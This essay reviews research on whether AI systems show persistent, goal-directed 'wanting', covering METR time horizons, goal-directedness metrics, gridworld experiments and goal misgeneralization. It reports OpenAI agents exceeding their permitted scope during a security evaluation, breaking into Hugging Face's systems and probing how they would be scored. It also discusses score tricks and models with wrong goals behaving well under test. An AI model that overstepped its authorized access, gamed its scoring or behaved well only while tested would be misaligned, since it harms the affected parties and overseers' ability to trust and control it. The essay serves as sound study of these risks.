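METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were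 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Soares's examples of long tasks are new engineering projects and series of books, which also need a good deal of judgement.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 hours or 37.

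The same proportional increase in task length can also add very different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the systems than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

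In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons for real research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal data showed that the length of task its systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

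### Why length doesn't measure wanting

METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A system that finishes a task like the debugging one has kept working towards the same outcome as new obstacles appeared. Longer horizons are therefore some evidence for Soares's prediction, at least if we count persistence within a task as wantlike.

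A system may fail a long task because it lacks persistence or because it lacks a skill. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at another third. This pattern looks more like missing skills than a lack of persistence, which would probably have spread the failures more evenly across tasks.

The horizon also provides little evidence about what a system is steering towards. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a system steering towards finishing the task will often do the same things as one steering towards a high score. METR's staff look for runs in which a model earned its score by a trick and correct the results. These corrections make the horizon a better measure of skill but remove some of the best evidence about goals.

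### Novels without wants?

The commenter forecast that AI systems would write novels competitive with those in bookshops by 1 December 2025, and expected them to do so without general goal-directedness. Judges had to compare the novels blind, but language models could replace human judges if they agreed with people at least 70 per cent of the time on similar comparisons.

The date passed without a clear answer. AI Central's *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* describes an automated workflow that produced three detective novels after its author supplied only the genre. In Tom's Guide's *I tried writing a book with ChatGPT*, a writer found the AI much more consistent with Novelcrafter, a program that tracks the plot and the characters' motivations across chapters. Both writers were describing their own projects, so their accounts don't show how the books would do in a blind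 comparison.

They do suggest why the forecast is hard to score. Software around the model helped keep these books on course, so a finished novel doesn't show that the model itself was trying to produce one. People can also supply the direction. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR investigation published in November 2026 found that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research while human researchers remained in control. Much of the gain came from using models as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

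This is roughly what Christiano and the commenter would expect, but Soares can reply that the arrangement as a whole still steers towards the outcome. To make progress, researchers have to measure how much the model itself uses its abilities to reach a goal.

### Do models do their best?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate goal-directedness from skill by comparing how well a model does with how well it could do:

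goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

A model's goal-directedness is 0 if it chooses at random and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if those abilities are poor. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Towers built from randomly picked blocks would average 15 centimetres. Suppose a model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 but averages 16.5. It gains 1.5 centimetres over random choice when it could have gained 2, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A model that measures less accurately and can average only 16 scores 1 if it reaches that average.

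Everitt and colleagues tested each model separately on the parts of the task, such as estimating the height of a single block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that applied the same skill to the whole task. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running every task 30 times for each number of blocks from three to five.

Each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, so the models had to measure repeatedly to get a good estimate. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. The resulting towers were worse than the model could have built by measuring as well as it was able to.

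Models did better at a task that tested persistence more directly. They had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height while a fifth of their actions were replaced with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash built imperfect towers but came close to what their abilities allowed. In another test, a tower fell down when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models ranked in much the same order for readiness to rebuild as they did on the main tasks, except for the Gemini models. Żurowski's beavers faced a similar test when a flood washed away their dam, and they rebuilt it.

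A low score doesn't prove that a model has no goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. As Everitt and colleagues point out, their score covers only the goal in the instructions, and animals also balance each goal against others, such as saving energy. The experiments date from March and April 2025, and today's leading models are much more capable, so the scores are out of date. The method would still work on newer models if the tasks were hard enough.

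### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, by giving it a map of a grid with walls and asking it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls.

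They also rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. This is a good test of plasticity, because a model that had memorised a set of turns would have done worse. The test was easier than the one Cross and Jackson set their spiders, though, because the model could always see the whole grid. Arghal and colleagues observed that agents based on language models, including some of the most capable, did poorly when they could see only part of the grid.

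In another version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door before it could reach the goal. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. Its success rate was 71 per cent with the key and 76 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance in about 100 pairs of runs.

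A useless key seems to attract the model somewhat as a recording of running water attracts a beaver. The model might have learned from other games that keys are worth collecting, or it might have inferred that the key mattered because the instructions explained what keys and doors do. Either way, the model still usually reached the goal, so the key diverted it without replacing the outcome it was pursuing.

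### Running past the coin

In an earlier and more striking example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games that generate new levels automatically, then changed the levels slightly. In one game, CoinRun, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the monsters and jumped over the gaps, but often ran past the coin to the end.

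*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with an agent that becomes incompetent in new surroundings. A more accurate world-model would probably help an incompetent agent, but it could make the behaviour of an agent with the wrong goal worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards that goal. This fits Soares's separate claims about persistence and unintended goals.

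But the CoinRun agent's goal is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) explains that researchers call something an agent's goal when the agent behaves as though it is pursuing it. An agent that had only learned to keep moving right and jump over obstacles would also reach the end of the level. Researchers could tell the difference by building levels where the agent must first go left to reach the end.

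Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels could reduce the problem. Developers can't always think of the right variations, so later researchers have looked for ways to find them automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual aim of training, which is to maximize the agent's average reward over all levels, with minimizing its greatest regret on any level. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets on a level and the best it could have got.

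Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in 10 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end gets 99 per cent of the possible reward, so training for a high average does little to change it. But its regret in those 10 levels is as large as it can be, so training to reduce the greatest regret would concentrate on them. The paper proves that an agent can come close to the highest average while pursuing the wrong goal, but not if it keeps its greatest regret low. In experiments on grids, existing methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find an agent with low regret in every level. The method also works only if training can generate the unusual levels and the reward scores them correctly.

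### Agents that went too far

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI and METR reported that the agents kept pursuing goals related to their task well beyond the scope OpenAI had permitted. METR judged that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

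This is stronger evidence of wantlike behaviour than a model rebuilding a tower, because nobody had designed these obstacles for the agents to overcome. It also answers part of the objection about chess programs, which can do nothing about events outside the game. These agents could represent things outside their assigned task and act on them. What they were steering towards is much less clear, and at least three explanations are possible:

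- *A lasting goal.* If the agents want high scores in general, they should also seek them in unrelated tasks, even when the instructions don't mention a score.
- *A goal set by the task.* If the agents cared about scoring only because it would help them do what they had been asked, they should lose interest in it when someone gives them a task that doesn't depend on it.
- *A learned habit.* If training had often rewarded agents for investigating how a test worked, they might do so whenever a task resembled a test, even when the score no longer mattered.

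We can't tell from the incident which explanation is right, because the agents were all taking the same kind of evaluation. Their interest in the scoring fits Mallen and Shlegeris's worry that training may favour passing tests over doing what the user wants. It also fits a goal set by the task, since knowing how an evaluation works helps an agent do well in it. Complicated behaviour alone doesn't rule out the third explanation, because an agent may string together many learned habits in a long, flexible sequence, as the digger wasp does.

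### Tests borrowed from rats

Everitt and colleagues have already adapted a psychology test in which a person can stop at any time and each further effort earns less than the last. They counted how many times a model measured a block before it gave an estimate. Habit was a problem here too, because a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, which makes it look very persistent.

They also changed how much the result seemed to matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when told to "really go for it", though still not as good as its abilities allowed, and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. This resembles outcome devaluation, but the discouraging message also asked "why bother", which comes close to telling the model to stop trying. Adams and Dickinson's rats had to work out for themselves that pressing the lever was not worthwhile once the pellets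 disgusted them.

An experiment closer to theirs might give an agent two programs that produce different reports. After the agent has learned which program produces which report, a message would say that one of the reports is no longer needed, without mentioning the programs. The agent would then choose which program to run, without seeing the results. A comparison group would learn that the other report was no longer needed. An agent that avoids the program that produces the unneeded report must have combined what it knows about the programs with what it knows about the reports.

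A capable language model would probably pass, because both facts would be in the text it had just read. The test would be harder if thousands of rewarded attempts in training had taught the agent to run the programs. Experimenters could do the same with scoring by training agents on scored tasks, telling them that the score no longer counts, and seeing whether they still investigate how the scoring works. If they did, they would be acting more from habit or for some other end. Stopping would show that they were sensitive to the score's value, but the experimenters would still have to try other tasks to find out whether the goal was lasting.

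AI systems also pose a problem that rats don't. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goal could behave well in a test because doing so served that goal. They therefore also trained simple programs to read information about the grid from the model's internal activity. The programs recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The activity carried more information about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards.

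The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. But reading a route from a system's activity doesn't prove that the activity guides its moves, and the same is true of the rats that pause where a maze forks. To test this in the model, the experimenters would have to change the goal's position on the internal map, leave the real grid unchanged, and see whether the model headed for the square where the altered map puts the goal.
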